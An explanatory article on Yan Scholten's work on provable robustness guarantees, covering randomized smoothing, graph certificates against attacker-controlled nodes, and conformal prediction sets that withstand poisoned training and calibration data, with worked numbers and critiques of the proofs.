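# Yan Scholten's research on provable robustness and reliability guarantees in machine learning

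## What a robustness guarantee is and how randomized smoothing gives one

Yan Scholten works on proofs about how machine learning models behave, mostly when someone has tampered with their input or their data. He is a doctoral student in Stephan Günnemann's group at the Technical University of Munich. His 2026 staff page dates the start of his doctorate to 2022 and lists a research visit to Carnegie Mellon University in 2025 and an internship at Microsoft Research Cambridge from March to June 2026. Scholten says he aims to make machine learning "more safe, reliable, and aligned with human values". The bibliography ML Anthology lists nine of his papers from 2022 to 2026, including five with him as first author.

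Most of this work starts from the problem of adversarial examples. An image classifier may do very well on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can usually find a change too small for the human eye to see that makes it return a wrong class. Random smudges rarely do this, so the attacker has to search for a change that works.

A proof of robustness needs a threat model, which is a stated set of changes that the attacker may make. Nobody can prove that a model withstands every conceivable change, since an attacker could then replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. For images, the threat model usually allows any change whose ℓ2 norm is below a certain limit. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a change with an ℓ2 norm of 1 could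 move one pixel by 255 brightness steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

The threat model also specifies when the attack happens. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the inputs to a finished model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the data used to train the model or calibrate it (tune its stated uncertainty on held-out examples). Poisoning is harder to reason about because a proof has to cover every model that could result from the altered data. The rest of this section deals with evasion.

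### Why a failed attack proves little

A certificate is a proof that a given prediction cannot change under any attack within a stated budget. Suppose the smallest change that flips a certain prediction has length r. Finding a flip at length 0.8 shows that r is at most 0.8, but searching at length 0.5 and finding nothing shows only that this particular search failed. A certificate at length 0.3 proves that r is at least 0.3, whatever attacks people invent later. As Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023) write in *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, attacks give an upper bound on a model's robustness and certificates give a lower one.

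Researchers are interested in lower bounds because defences without proofs have often failed. Many of these defences were heuristics, meaning training tricks and filters that stopped the attacks known at the time. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attackers later broke many of them. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (NeurIPS 2022), by Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, gives the same warning about models for graph data, where most work on robustness used such heuristics. The 2023 paper repeats the warning.

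Most certification methods are conservative. They may fail to certify a prediction that is in fact stable, so a missing certificate is not evidence that the prediction is unstable. Exact methods determine whether a prediction is stable, but they analyze the network unit by unit. As of 2019, none had scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 units, which were far too small for ImageNet, the standard collection of full-size photographs.

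### The vote and the worst classifier

Randomized smoothing gives a robustness guarantee without analysing the network. It makes many copies of an input x and adds to every pixel of every copy an independent random number from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with spread σ. It then runs the original network, called the base classifier, on each copy and returns the class with the most votes. This voting procedure is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier remains as fragile as before.

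Let p be the label probability of the winning class, the share of noisy copies that the base classifier assigns to it. If an attacker adds a change δ to the input x, the noisy copies scatter around x + δ instead. When δ is small compared with σ, the two distributions of noisy copies overlap heavily, so the winning class's share cannot change much.

The only known fact about the base classifier is that it gives the winning class a share p of the votes around x. Many classifiers fit that fact, so the guarantee must hold for the least robust of them, the one that gives the winning class the smallest share around x + δ. To construct it, one ranks the noisy images by how many times more likely they are around x than around x + δ, then assigns the winning class from the top of the ranking until its share around x reaches p. This reasoning comes from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on statistical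 tests.

With Gaussian noise the list has a simple shape. The relative likelihood of an image under the two clouds depends only on how far it lies in the direction of δ, so the worst classifier cuts the space with a flat wall at right angles to δ. Everything on the near side gets the winning class. For the near side to hold a share p of the cloud around x, the wall must stand at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Moving the cloud toward the wall by the length of δ leaves the winning class with a share of

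Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues thus showed that the majority vote stays the same for every change shorter than this bound.

If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the certified radius is about 0.64. A change of length 0.3 leaves the winning class with at least 75% of the votes, and a change of length 0.6 leaves it with at least 53%. At 0.64, the worst-case classifier reaches a tie. The radius grows slowly as the vote becomes more decisive, reaching 1.16 at p = 0.99 and 1.55 at p = 0.999.

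The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the classifier can be arbitrarily large and opaque. The radius is also tight, meaning that no proof using only the vote shares at x can certify a larger one. For any change longer than the radius, some base classifier has those same vote shares at x but a vote that flips under the change. Earlier proofs by other groups gave smaller radii for the same procedure.

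A robustness guarantee does not ensure that the prediction is correct. A smoothed classifier can misclassify a cat as a dog and still be provably robust on that input. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so one has to estimate it from a finite number of noisy copies, and the estimate may be too high. The usual solution is to replace the estimate with the Clopper-Pearson lower bound. Classifying each noisy copy is like tossing a coin that lands heads with unknown probability p. After n tosses with k heads, the bound is the value of p at which k or more heads would occur with probability α, a small error rate chosen in advance. The true p lies below this bound with probability at most α, so using the bound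 in place of p gives a radius that holds with confidence 1 − α.

With α = 0.001 and 900 votes out of 1,000, the lower limit on the winning class's share is about 0.867, and the radius in the example drops from 0.64 to 0.56. With 90,000 votes out of 100,000, the radius is 0.63. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the winning class and then 100,000 fresh ones to bound its share. Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius, because n votes out of n show only that the class's true share is at least α^(1/n). At α = 0.001, the maximum radius is about 2.5σ for 1,000 copies and 3.8σ for 100,000, so using a hundred times as many copies raises it by about half.

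The remaining error comes from the noise draws. If the estimate is sound, the guarantee covers all attacks within the radius at once. Still, *LipNeXt* (2026), which pursues certificates without randomness, counts it as a basic limitation that smoothing can certify an input that is not robust. At prediction time, an attacker who stays within the radius can also push the vote close to a tie, and a system that draws only a few noisy copies will then often abstain. The certificate rules out a switch to another class, but it may not stop an attacker who only wants the system to abstain.

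### What smoothing costs

The first drawback is lower accuracy. A larger σ gives a larger radius but also obscures more of the image. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues with σ = 0.25 classifies 67% of test images correctly when there is no attack, and 49% are both correct and certified at radius 0.5. Doubling the noise to σ = 0.5 lowers accuracy without an attack to 57%, with 37% of images correct and certified at radius 1. At σ = 1, the classifier can certify a radius of 3, but only 12% of images are both correct and certified at that radius, and accuracy without an attack falls to 44%.

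These figures already depend on training the base classifier on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) treats this as a serious practical drawback because, although the theorem holds for any model, a model trained without noise tends to get only trivial certificates. One workaround is to pass the noisy copies through a denoiser, often a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise), before an ordinary classifier votes on them.

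*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses this denoising set-up and reduces, but does not eliminate, the trade-off by choosing σ separately for each input. The proof would fail if an attacker could change the input enough for the rule to pick a different σ, so the theorem requires σ to stay constant throughout the certified ball. To ensure this, a second smoothed classifier with its own certificate chooses σ, and the final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, certified accuracy at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 was 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% higher in relative terms than with earlier methods that adapt the noise. The method takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

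Most recent work tries to reduce the computation that certification requires. In 2019, one ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 such images would take over 1,500 hours. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 images, and most later evaluations have stopped at 1,000 or fewer, according to *LipNeXt*. Prediction without a certificate is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of the image. But a certificate still usually requires tens or hundreds of thousands of copies, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle both pictures and text.

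Park and colleagues do this work before deployment. They train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image in one run. They then measure how far the surrogate tends to overestimate the winning share on held-out images, and subtract a fixed safety margin from every later prediction. Certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of what sampling achieves with a fixed number of runs, up to 10,000. After roughly 100,000 queries, the surrogate has saved as much computation as it took to prepare its training data. The margin is valid if inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out images, an assumption that fails for images an attacker has already altered.

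In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace the certificate with a faster test, for instance whether the model's top score exceeds a threshold. (Bojchevski also co-wrote Scholten's 2022 and 2023 papers.) They set the threshold on unlabelled clean data so that the test rarely accepts a prediction that an attack has flipped. On ImageNet, at the small radius of 0.14, certification drops from 1,950 model runs to one. The whole procedure drops from 2,000 runs to 51, because choosing the label by vote still takes 50. The share of certified inputs falls from 70% to 56%. Running the full certificate on inputs that fail the test restores that share but raises the average to 829 runs.

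This method is less demanding, but its guarantee is weaker. The bound limits wrong approvals to a chosen fraction, 5% in this experiment, on average over future inputs. It guarantees nothing about any particular input, class or group of inputs, so it is not a certificate in the sense defined above. An average guarantee may be enough for a photo-sorting service, but it offers little protection when one specific decision matters and an attacker can choose which one to target. *LipNeXt* instead keeps a deterministic guarantee for each input, using networks whose output provably cannot change faster than a set rate as the input changes. It scales this approach to models with a billion parameters, so smoothing is no longer the only option for large models, as it was in 2019. However, the approach requires a network built for the purpose.

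The last limitation is that guarantees weaken as the dimension d, the number of values in an input, grows. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) proves, for a broad class of noise distributions, that the largest certifiable radius shrinks as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) for attacks measured in an ℓp norm with p above 2 (here p is the order of the norm, not a vote share). If the threat model limits only the largest change to any single pixel, the radius shrinks as 1/√d. The exponent is zero at p = 2, but Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues show in *Completing the Picture* (2021), from Günnemann's group, that a similar limit holds there for all continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin.

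The Gaussian radius σΦ⁻¹(p) does not contain d, which makes the result of Wu and colleagues easy to misread. They bound the certified radius relative to the size of the noise, at no more than about 5/√d times the radius of a ball that holds nearly the winning class's share of the noise. Gaussian noise in d dimensions has a typical length of σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and leave a limit of roughly 5σ. A standard ImageNet input has about 150,000 values, so noise at σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194. The example above certified a change of 0.64, which means the model has to recognize images under noise about 300 times longer than the change it is certified against.

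Cohen and colleagues partly address this by pointing out that larger images tolerate more noise per pixel before their content disappears, so σ can grow with resolution. The faster methods of 2025 and 2026 have the same limit because they still derive their guarantees from bounds on the same Gaussian vote. The radius is already the largest that vote shares alone can certify, so a stronger guarantee needs something more, such as a narrower threat model or knowledge of how the network passes information along.

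## 2022–2023: guarantees for graphs and images against altered inputs

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a network, such as the users of a social network or the papers in a citation index. Each node starts with a list of features, and each layer of the model updates the node's description using messages from its neighbours. With two layers, a prediction depends on everything within two steps of the node, which is called its receptive field. An attacker who controls one account can therefore change how the model classifies another user's account.

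In 2022, Scholten and colleagues studied an attacker who controls up to ρ nodes in a graph and can arbitrarily change all of their features, but not the edges. Earlier smoothing certificates for graphs treated the network as a black box and limited how many individual feature values could change across the whole graph. The 2022 method, message-interception smoothing, uses the architecture's message passing, in which altered features affect a prediction only if a message carries them to the target node.

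### Intercepting messages

The method makes many random copies of the graph. In each copy, it deletes each edge with probability p_d and hides each node with probability p_a by replacing all of its features with a fixed token. Levine and Feizi introduced this kind of hiding, called ablation, for image pixels in 2020. The prediction is the majority vote over the copies, as in Gaussian smoothing.

Let Δ be the probability that at least one message from a hostile node reaches the target. In the copies where none arrives, the network receives the same input with or without the attack, so it casts the same vote. The attack can change at most a share Δ of the votes. At worst it takes that share from the leading class and gives it to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if

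p₁ − p₂ > 2Δ,

where p₁ and p₂ are the label probabilities of the top two classes. The experiments bound both from samples with 99% confidence.

If the method only hides nodes and deletes no edges, the hostile messages are all blocked only when it hides all ρ hostile nodes, so Δ = 1 − p_a^ρ. With p_a = 0.85, one hostile node gives Δ = 0.15, and the top class needs a lead of 30 percentage points. Four hostile nodes give Δ = 0.478 and a required lead of almost 96 points. Five give Δ = 0.556 and a required lead of more than 111 points, which is impossible, so four is the limit for any classifier, even one that votes unanimously. To certify ten nodes, p_a would have to exceed 0.933, leaving the network with the features of fewer than 7 nodes in 100. The Gaussian radius has no such limit, since it grows without bound as the true label probability approaches 1.

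Deleting edges raises the maximum number of hostile nodes the guarantee can cover, and it helps more against distant attackers. A message that has to cross ℓ edges gets through with probability (1 − p_d)^ℓ(1 − p_a). In one of the main experiments, p_d = 0.31 and p_a = 0.794, so a message arrives with probability 0.69 × 0.206 = 0.142 from a direct neighbour and 0.098 from a node two steps away. Hiding alone at this p_a could only just cover three hostile nodes. Edge deletion raises the maximum to four direct neighbours or six nodes at two steps.

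Those figures assume a single path from each hostile node to the target. A hostile node two steps away with two separate paths reaches the target with probability 0.149, slightly more often than the direct neighbour, so the certificate is weaker in densely connected parts of a graph.

Computing Δ exactly usually takes too much computation, because the number of terms doubles with every additional path and the worst choice of hostile nodes is unknown. Scholten and colleagues therefore treat the paths as independent, which can overestimate Δ but not underestimate it, and assume that the attacker controls the ρ most dangerous nodes. These simplifications seem to loosen the bound only slightly, and the bound is exact for a single hostile node and a network of at most two layers. They also derived an exact formula for tree-shaped receptive fields, which a quarter of the nodes in their main dataset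 have. They found that it may improve the bound rather little, because a worst-case attacker spreads out over separate branches, where the paths are independent.

The calculation needs the list of paths, so the defender has to know the graph's structure. An attacker who adds edges creates paths that the calculation doesn't include. This is a serious limitation in social networks, where a fake account can follow almost anyone.

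### Results on citation networks

The main dataset is Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 papers in seven classes. Many earlier studies gave the model access to the whole graph during training, including the test nodes. A model that ignores edges can then memorize the labels and be unaffected by any adversarial message, so the robustness figures are meaningless. In most of their experiments, Scholten and colleagues therefore add the test nodes only after training.

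Scholten and colleagues return to the older design to compare its speed with that of a 2020 certificate by Bojchevski and colleagues. The 2020 method draws a million samples and takes up to 25 minutes on Cora-ML. Interception smoothing stops improving after 2,000 samples, which take 17 seconds, plus 8 seconds of preparation. Scholten's team suspects that the difference arises because interception smoothing's certificate has a fixed limit. More samples keep raising a Gaussian-type certificate but cannot raise this one past that limit. If they are right, the method is fast partly because of the limit, which is also its main weakness.

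The strength of the guarantees is harder to compare because nobody had previously certified a graph model against an attacker who controls entire nodes. Scholten and colleagues constructed a baseline by dividing the older certificate's budget of feature changes by the number of features per node. A Cora-ML node has 2,879 features, so the older certificate would have to tolerate 2,879 changes to cover a single attacker-controlled node. Interception smoothing easily outperforms this baseline, but the older certificate would look much better on a graph with only a few features per node. The comparison shows that earlier certificates do not cover this attacker, but it is weak evidence of how good the new one is.

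A more informative experiment uses a standard preprocessing step to thin the graph before classification, cutting the number of edges by about 8.5%, from 15,962 to 14,606 (counting both directions). Accuracy stays at 80%, and the model can certify noticeably more predictions against attackers two steps away, because the thinned graph has fewer paths to block and fewer nodes within range. A black-box certificate gains nothing directly from a sparser graph. The guarantee holds for the thinned graph, however, so it assumes that the attacker acts after the thinning and cannot influence which edges are removed.

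In the same experiments, hiding 70% or 80% of nodes also hides the target node's own features in most copies, which lowers accuracy. To avoid this, Scholten and colleagues add a side channel that always passes on the target's unmasked features. The guarantee still covers changes to neighbouring nodes, but no longer covers changes to the target itself. This is a limitation in fraud detection, where the owner of the target account is often the attacker.

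The method also has trouble with large graphs. On ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 nodes, it still produces certificates, but its accuracy is only 53% even without an attack.

### Noise on part of the input

Ablation can handle a change of any size because it removes all information from the parts of the input it is applied to. Gaussian noise preserves more of the image but is added to every pixel, even if the attacker can alter only a few. In 2023 Scholten and colleagues combined the two in hierarchical smoothing. Its threat model limits the attacker to altering at most r parts of the input (pixels of an image or nodes of a graph), with a total change of length at most ε.

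The method selects each part with probability q and adds noise only to the selected parts. The classifier also receives a marker that shows which parts these are, and this marker makes the proof manageable. Suppose one altered pixel escapes selection. Its exact value then appears in the noisy copy, so the copy can come from the original image or from the altered one, but never from both. This happens with probability Δ = 1 − q^r, and the proof gives up all of these votes: it assumes that the winning class received every one of them before the attack and receives none afterwards. In the remaining copies every altered pixel carries noise. There an existing certificate applies to the altered pixels alone, with the label probability p corrected to (p − Δ)/(1 − Δ). For Gaussian noise with spread σ, the prediction is safe if

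ε < σ[Φ⁻¹((p − Δ)/(1 − Δ)) − Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − Δ)))].

With a selection probability of 0.85 and three altered pixels, Δ is 1 − 0.85³ = 0.386. The correction lowers a label probability of 0.95 to 0.919. The two terms in the bracket are then 1.396 and 0.893, so at σ = 0.5 the tolerated change is about 0.25.

Both older methods are special cases. If q = 1, every pixel gets noise, so Δ is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary Gaussian radius σΦ⁻¹(p). If the method replaces the selected pixels with a token instead of adding noise, the remaining copies are identical for both images. The condition then reduces to p − Δ > 1/2, which does not limit the size of the change.

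In the worked example, both special cases would give a stronger guarantee than the mixed certificate. With the same label probability of 0.95, ordinary Gaussian noise tolerates a change of 0.82 spread over any number of pixels, and ablation tolerates changes of any size to three pixels. The mixed certificate can do better only if the network keeps a higher label probability than it would under full noise or full masking. It could, since it receives 15% of the pixels clean and the rest merely noisy, but this has to be tested experimentally.

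Scholten and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with an attacker who may change three of an image's 1,024 pixels by a total of 0.35. On Cora-ML, the attacker may delete up to 40 features of one node. Without smoothing, the models reach 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 80% on Cora-ML. For each method, they tried many noise settings and plotted accuracy without an attack against certified accuracy. Additive noise preserved accuracy better than ablation but certified less. Hierarchical smoothing reached combinations of accuracy and certified accuracy that neither baseline matched, for example at selection probabilities of 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.81 on Cora-ML. The advantage was clearest for attackers who change a few parts of the input a lot. It disappears if the attacker can change every part, because the method then becomes ordinary smoothing.

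The paper plots the certified accuracies without stating them as numbers, so the exact size of the gain is hard to determine. The image experiment also covers 1,000 settings for hierarchical smoothing but only 100 for Gaussian noise and 50 for ablation, with one trained classifier per setting, which gives hierarchical smoothing more chances of a good result by luck. Some imbalance is natural, because hierarchical smoothing has two parameters to tune and each baseline has one. The graph result is firmer, because hierarchical smoothing still performed best on Cora-ML, where all three methods had 1,000 settings, each averaged over five runs.

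The extra computation is negligible because certification only adds the calculation of q^r. Training and certifying an image classifier took 9.9 hours on average, compared with 8.6 for Gaussian noise and 13.3 for ablation.

Hierarchical smoothing has the same limit as ablation certificates because q^r must stay above one half. At q = 0.85, it can never certify more than four altered pixels. Certifying 50 would require q to be above 0.986, but then nearly the whole image is noisy and the method differs little from ordinary Gaussian smoothing. The method is therefore useful only against attackers who can alter just a few parts of the input.

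### When distance is the wrong measure

All these threat models treat two inputs as the same if the distance between them is small. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, show that this can be wrong. Renumbering a graph's nodes changes much of its table of edges, and turning a molecule by 180° changes its coordinates, but the graph and the molecule stay the same. Sometimes the correct output must change too. If a drone's camera rotates, a trajectory predicted from its footage should rotate with it. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore measure distance after aligning the two inputs as closely as the task's symmetries allow, and compare the predictions after undoing the same transformation. The choice of symmetries depends on the task, since ignoring rotation is reasonable for cell nuclei but makes a 6 indistinguishable from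 a 9. If the model has exactly the same symmetries as the task, an ordinary certificate also guarantees robustness under the new distance. Existing certificates for edge changes in graphs thus hold under any renumbering of the nodes, even though the aligned distance between two graphs is NP-hard to compute. In a test on molecules, the researchers bounded how far predicted forces could shift when atoms moved by up to 2 femtometres in total, and the bounds were 2 to 13 times smaller than the model's average error. These movements are tiny even compared with an atom, so the result concerns measurement error more than sabotage. The approach also requires knowing the symmetries in advance, and some strong models, such as vision transformers, do not have them.

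### Graph certificates since 2025

*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) covers added edges, which interception smoothing cannot. It uses a fixed rule to split the graph into many subgraphs, classifies the target in each one and takes a vote. In one version, all of a node's outgoing edges go into the same subgraph, so a hostile node can corrupt only one vote, even if the attacker has just created it and linked it to thousands of others. The prediction is safe if the leading class is ahead by more than twice the number of corrupted votes, which is the same 2Δ condition counted in whole votes. The method uses no sampling, so the guarantee holds with certainty, not just with 99% confidence.

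The reported numbers are also much larger than those for interception smoothing. About 70% of node predictions stayed correct and certified against 200 arbitrary changes, and the method ran on a graph of Amazon purchases with two million nodes. Li and Wang compared it with two other certificates but not with interception smoothing, so the difference has not been measured directly.

Splitting has its own drawback, because each subgraph holds few edges and gives the classifier little information about a node's surroundings. Random noise on the edges causes similar damage. To certify against added edges, a smoothing method has to add false ones, and adding each possible edge with a probability of 0.1 can reduce accuracy to below 50%. On a graph the size of Cora-ML, that would add roughly 395,000 false edges to fewer than 8,000 real ones.

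*AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the CCS security conference in November 2026, repairs this damage before the vote. It uses the similarity of node features to remove implausible edges from each noisy copy and restore likely ones, then discards the classifier's low-confidence votes. The cleaning step needs no new proof because it counts as part of the base classifier, and Lai and colleagues prove that a guarantee still holds after votes are discarded.

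On Citeseer, another citation network, certified accuracy against up to 20 added edges rose from 14.7% to 72.6%, with less than 1% more running time. The gain is large partly because the starting accuracy was no better than guessing among six classes. The certificate assumes that an attacker can change edges but not features, and the cleaning step uses features to recognize false edges. It does not cover an attacker who rewrites the features of whole nodes, as in the 2022 paper.

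These guarantees all protect a model that has already been trained. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) extends vote counting to poisoned training graphs, where the attack can corrupt the classifiers that vote.

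## 2024–2025: prediction sets that withstand poisoned data

Scholten's next paper, *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024), moved from altered inputs to poisoned data and from single labels to sets of labels. Conformal prediction uses any classifier to produce a set of labels with a known chance of containing the right one. A doctor reading a scan, for example, may prefer a short list of diagnoses with this guarantee to one confident guess. Scholten and Günnemann studied how to keep the sets stable when an attacker has tampered with the data behind them.

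### How conformal prediction works

The most common version, split conformal prediction, trains a classifier on some of the labelled data and sets the rest aside as a calibration set. A score function rates how well a label fits an input, and the simplest choice is the probability the classifier gives the label. The method scores the true label of every calibration example and picks a threshold that about 90% of these scores reach. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose score reaches the threshold.

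With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90%, the threshold can be the 100th-lowest score. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 ranks in the combined list. It falls below the threshold with probability 100/1,001, just under 10%. Coverage, the probability that the set contains the true label, is therefore at least 90%. This guarantee requires only exchangeability, meaning that the order of the examples carries no information. It holds even for a bad classifier, although a bad classifier produces larger sets.

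Coverage is an average over inputs. A method can reach 90% by covering nearly every easy image and only half of the hard ones.

### What poisoning can change

An attacker who can edit the calibration set can move the threshold. Deleting low-scoring examples raises the threshold, so the sets shrink and lose true labels. Adding mislabelled images, which score low, reduces it and fills the sets with wrong labels. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) describes the same two attacks for organisations that pool their calibration scores. Participants can make the prediction intervals too narrow by reporting errors near zero, or too wide to be useful by reporting the largest possible errors. The attacks in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* target specific examples and manipulate their stated uncertainty.

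Poisoned training data change the score function. Average coverage usually still holds, because calibration uses the scores of the trained classifier, poisoned or not. Coverage can fail if the attacker knows the calibration images and trains the model to behave differently on them. Even when coverage holds, the attacker can make the sets much less useful or change the set for one chosen patient.

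Scholten and Günnemann therefore define a guarantee for each prediction set. A set is coverage reliable if no attack within the budget can remove a label from it, and size reliable if no such attack can add one. The budget limits how many training and calibration examples the attacker may insert, delete or relabel. Any change to an example's features counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. As with other certificates, neither property guarantees that the set contains the true label, which about one set in ten lacks even before any attack.

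### Splitting the data and voting

The method, reliable prediction sets, builds on a defence for ordinary classifiers. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training set into parts, trained one classifier on each part and returned the label with the most votes. They assigned each image to a part using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns an image into a number, in this case by adding up its pixel values. Because an image's part depends only on the image itself, inserting or deleting one image doesn't move any others and can change only one vote. Training also has to be deterministic, or a classifier's vote could change even when its data did not.

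Scholten and Günnemann base a label's score on its share of the votes. They pass the shares through a softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to one, and they found that this prevents overly large sets. With raw shares, all labels without votes score zero, so a threshold of zero would admit them all on every image. The softmax gives these labels a higher score when the classifiers disagree than when they agree.

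An attacker who poisons r training examples can change at most r votes. To find the highest score a label could reach, the certificate moves r votes to it one at a time, each from whichever other label has the most votes at that point. A similar procedure gives the lowest score. Doing this for every calibration image gives the highest and lowest possible thresholds. A label cannot leave the set if its lowest possible score reaches the highest possible threshold. The certificate is pessimistic because it allows the attacker to corrupt different classifiers for each image, whereas a real attacker must use one poisoned dataset for all of them.

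To defend against calibration poisoning, the hash also splits the calibration set. Each part gives its own threshold and prediction set, and the final set keeps the labels that appear in enough of these sets. Suppose there are 22 parts, and each set contains the true label with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The true label then appears in 17 or fewer sets with probability 6.2%, and in 18 or fewer with probability 17.2%. Since the error may not exceed 10%, the final set can leave out labels that appear in 17 or fewer sets but must keep those that appear in 18 or more.

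One poisoned calibration example affects only one part. A label in all 22 sets survives four poisoned examples, but a fifth could remove it. A label in none of the sets stays out despite 17 poisoned examples. Adding parts increases robustness slowly. With 40 parts, a label needs 34 sets, so one that appears in all 40 survives six poisoned examples. At 90% coverage, each part must also have at least nine examples left after any deletions by the attacker.

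### Results on CIFAR-10

Scholten and Günnemann tested the method with ResNet18, a standard image network, using 1,000 images for calibration and 9,000 for testing. They averaged their results over five trained models, with five calibration splits for each.

| Poisoned data | Parts | Coverage on clean data | Mean set size | Certified share of sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 22 calibration | 90.2% | 0.94 | over 93% coverage reliable at 4 points; over 87% size reliable at 15 |
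| Training | 100 training | 90.7% | 3.18 | over 34% coverage reliable at 4 points |
| Both | 100 training, 40 calibration | 92% | 3.41 | over 31% coverage reliable at 3 training and 3 calibration points |

With four poisoned calibration points, only unanimous labels are safe, so the 93% is the share of sets in which all 22 parts agree on every label. The mean set size of 0.94 implies that at least 6% of images get no label, and an empty set is coverage reliable by definition because it has no labels to remove. Empty sets may therefore account for six or more of the 93 percentage points.

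Protection against training poisoning increases set size much more. The sets have a mean size of 3.18 and 90.7% coverage, so the average set contains about 2.3 wrong labels, compared with about 0.04 in the calibration experiment. A user given "cat, dog or deer" still has to find out which is correct, and a system that must act without a person can do little with such an answer. Nearly two thirds of these sets also have no coverage guarantee against four poisoned examples among 50,000.

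The cause is that classifiers trained on small parts of the data are less accurate, which Scholten and Günnemann name as their main limitation. With 100 parts, each classifier is trained on only about 500 images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, splitting the data into just ten parts cuts each classifier's accuracy from at least 70% to about 30%, and the average prediction set then contains more than 42 labels. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet reduces the average set to about 18 labels with 100 parts, but the guarantee then covers only the data used for fine-tuning. Training 100 small classifiers on CIFAR-10 took 2.4 hours, slightly less than training one on all the data.

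Levine and Feizi had met the same trade-off. On CIFAR-10, their vote was 70% accurate with 50 parts and 45% with 1,000. It lost far less accuracy when the attacker could only flip labels, because every classifier could then learn from all the images without their labels. With 1,000 parts, the vote was still 89% accurate, and its predictions for half of the test images withstood 392 flipped labels. The loss may be hard to avoid when attackers can insert arbitrary examples. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partition-and-vote defences come within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, provided that their classifiers learn from as few examples as possible. Large improvements would then require classifiers that need less data.

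### Problems with the calibration vote

The proof that the merged sets keep 90% coverage on clean data has a gap. In their Appendix D, Scholten and Günnemann assume that the 22 sets contain the true label independently of one another, because the sets come from separate calibration data. But all 22 sets are for the same test image, so if its true label has an unusually low score, most of them will miss it.

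The proof takes its argument from *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024), which proves the result only for a fixed target, such as an unknown average. Gasparin and Ramdas warn that the independence is lost when the target is random, such as the label of a new image. (Scholten and Günnemann did correct another error in that result, a cut-off that was one vote too strict.) Gasparin and Ramdas also give a bound that holds under any dependence, but for 18 of 22 sets it guarantees only 56% coverage. For a simple majority it guarantees 80%, which is also a theorem in the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024).

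The actual loss is much smaller, and one can calculate it because all 22 sets use the same score function and only the ranks of the scores matter. If each part holds 45 images, its fourth-lowest score is the highest threshold that still gives that part 90% coverage. When every part uses this threshold, the merged set covers the true label about 88% of the time, so the theorem is false as stated. When every part uses its third-lowest score instead, coverage is about 91%. The measured 90.2% lies between the two, and coverage also stayed close to 90% over 100 repetitions with 10 and 20 parts. The error therefore seems to matter little in practice, and careful rounding could repair it. The certificates of coverage and size reliability do not use the independence assumption.

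More seriously, the calibration data may not need splitting. If all 1,000 calibration images set a single threshold, changing four of them can raise it from the 100th-lowest score to the 104th at most. The attack can then remove only labels whose scores lie between these two, and the true label of a new image has a score in that range with probability 4/1,001, or 0.4%. Wrong labels in that range would add to this figure, but the CIFAR-10 sets contain few. So ordinary conformal prediction would probably keep about 99% of sets coverage reliable when four calibration points are changed, compared with 93% when the data are split into 22 parts. Scholten and Günnemann do not report this comparison.

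*Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) supports this view for regression, where the prediction set is an interval. It shows that if an attacker replaces a share of the calibration data smaller than the permitted error rate, the length of an ordinary interval changes by a limited amount, whatever the false data look like. The limit is looser when few clean scores lie near the threshold. The paper's bound for poisoned training data applies only to learning methods whose predictions change little when a few examples change. Zhang, Zhang and He prove this property for a regularized linear model, but a neural network may not have it. Splitting therefore has a clearer purpose for training data than for calibration data.

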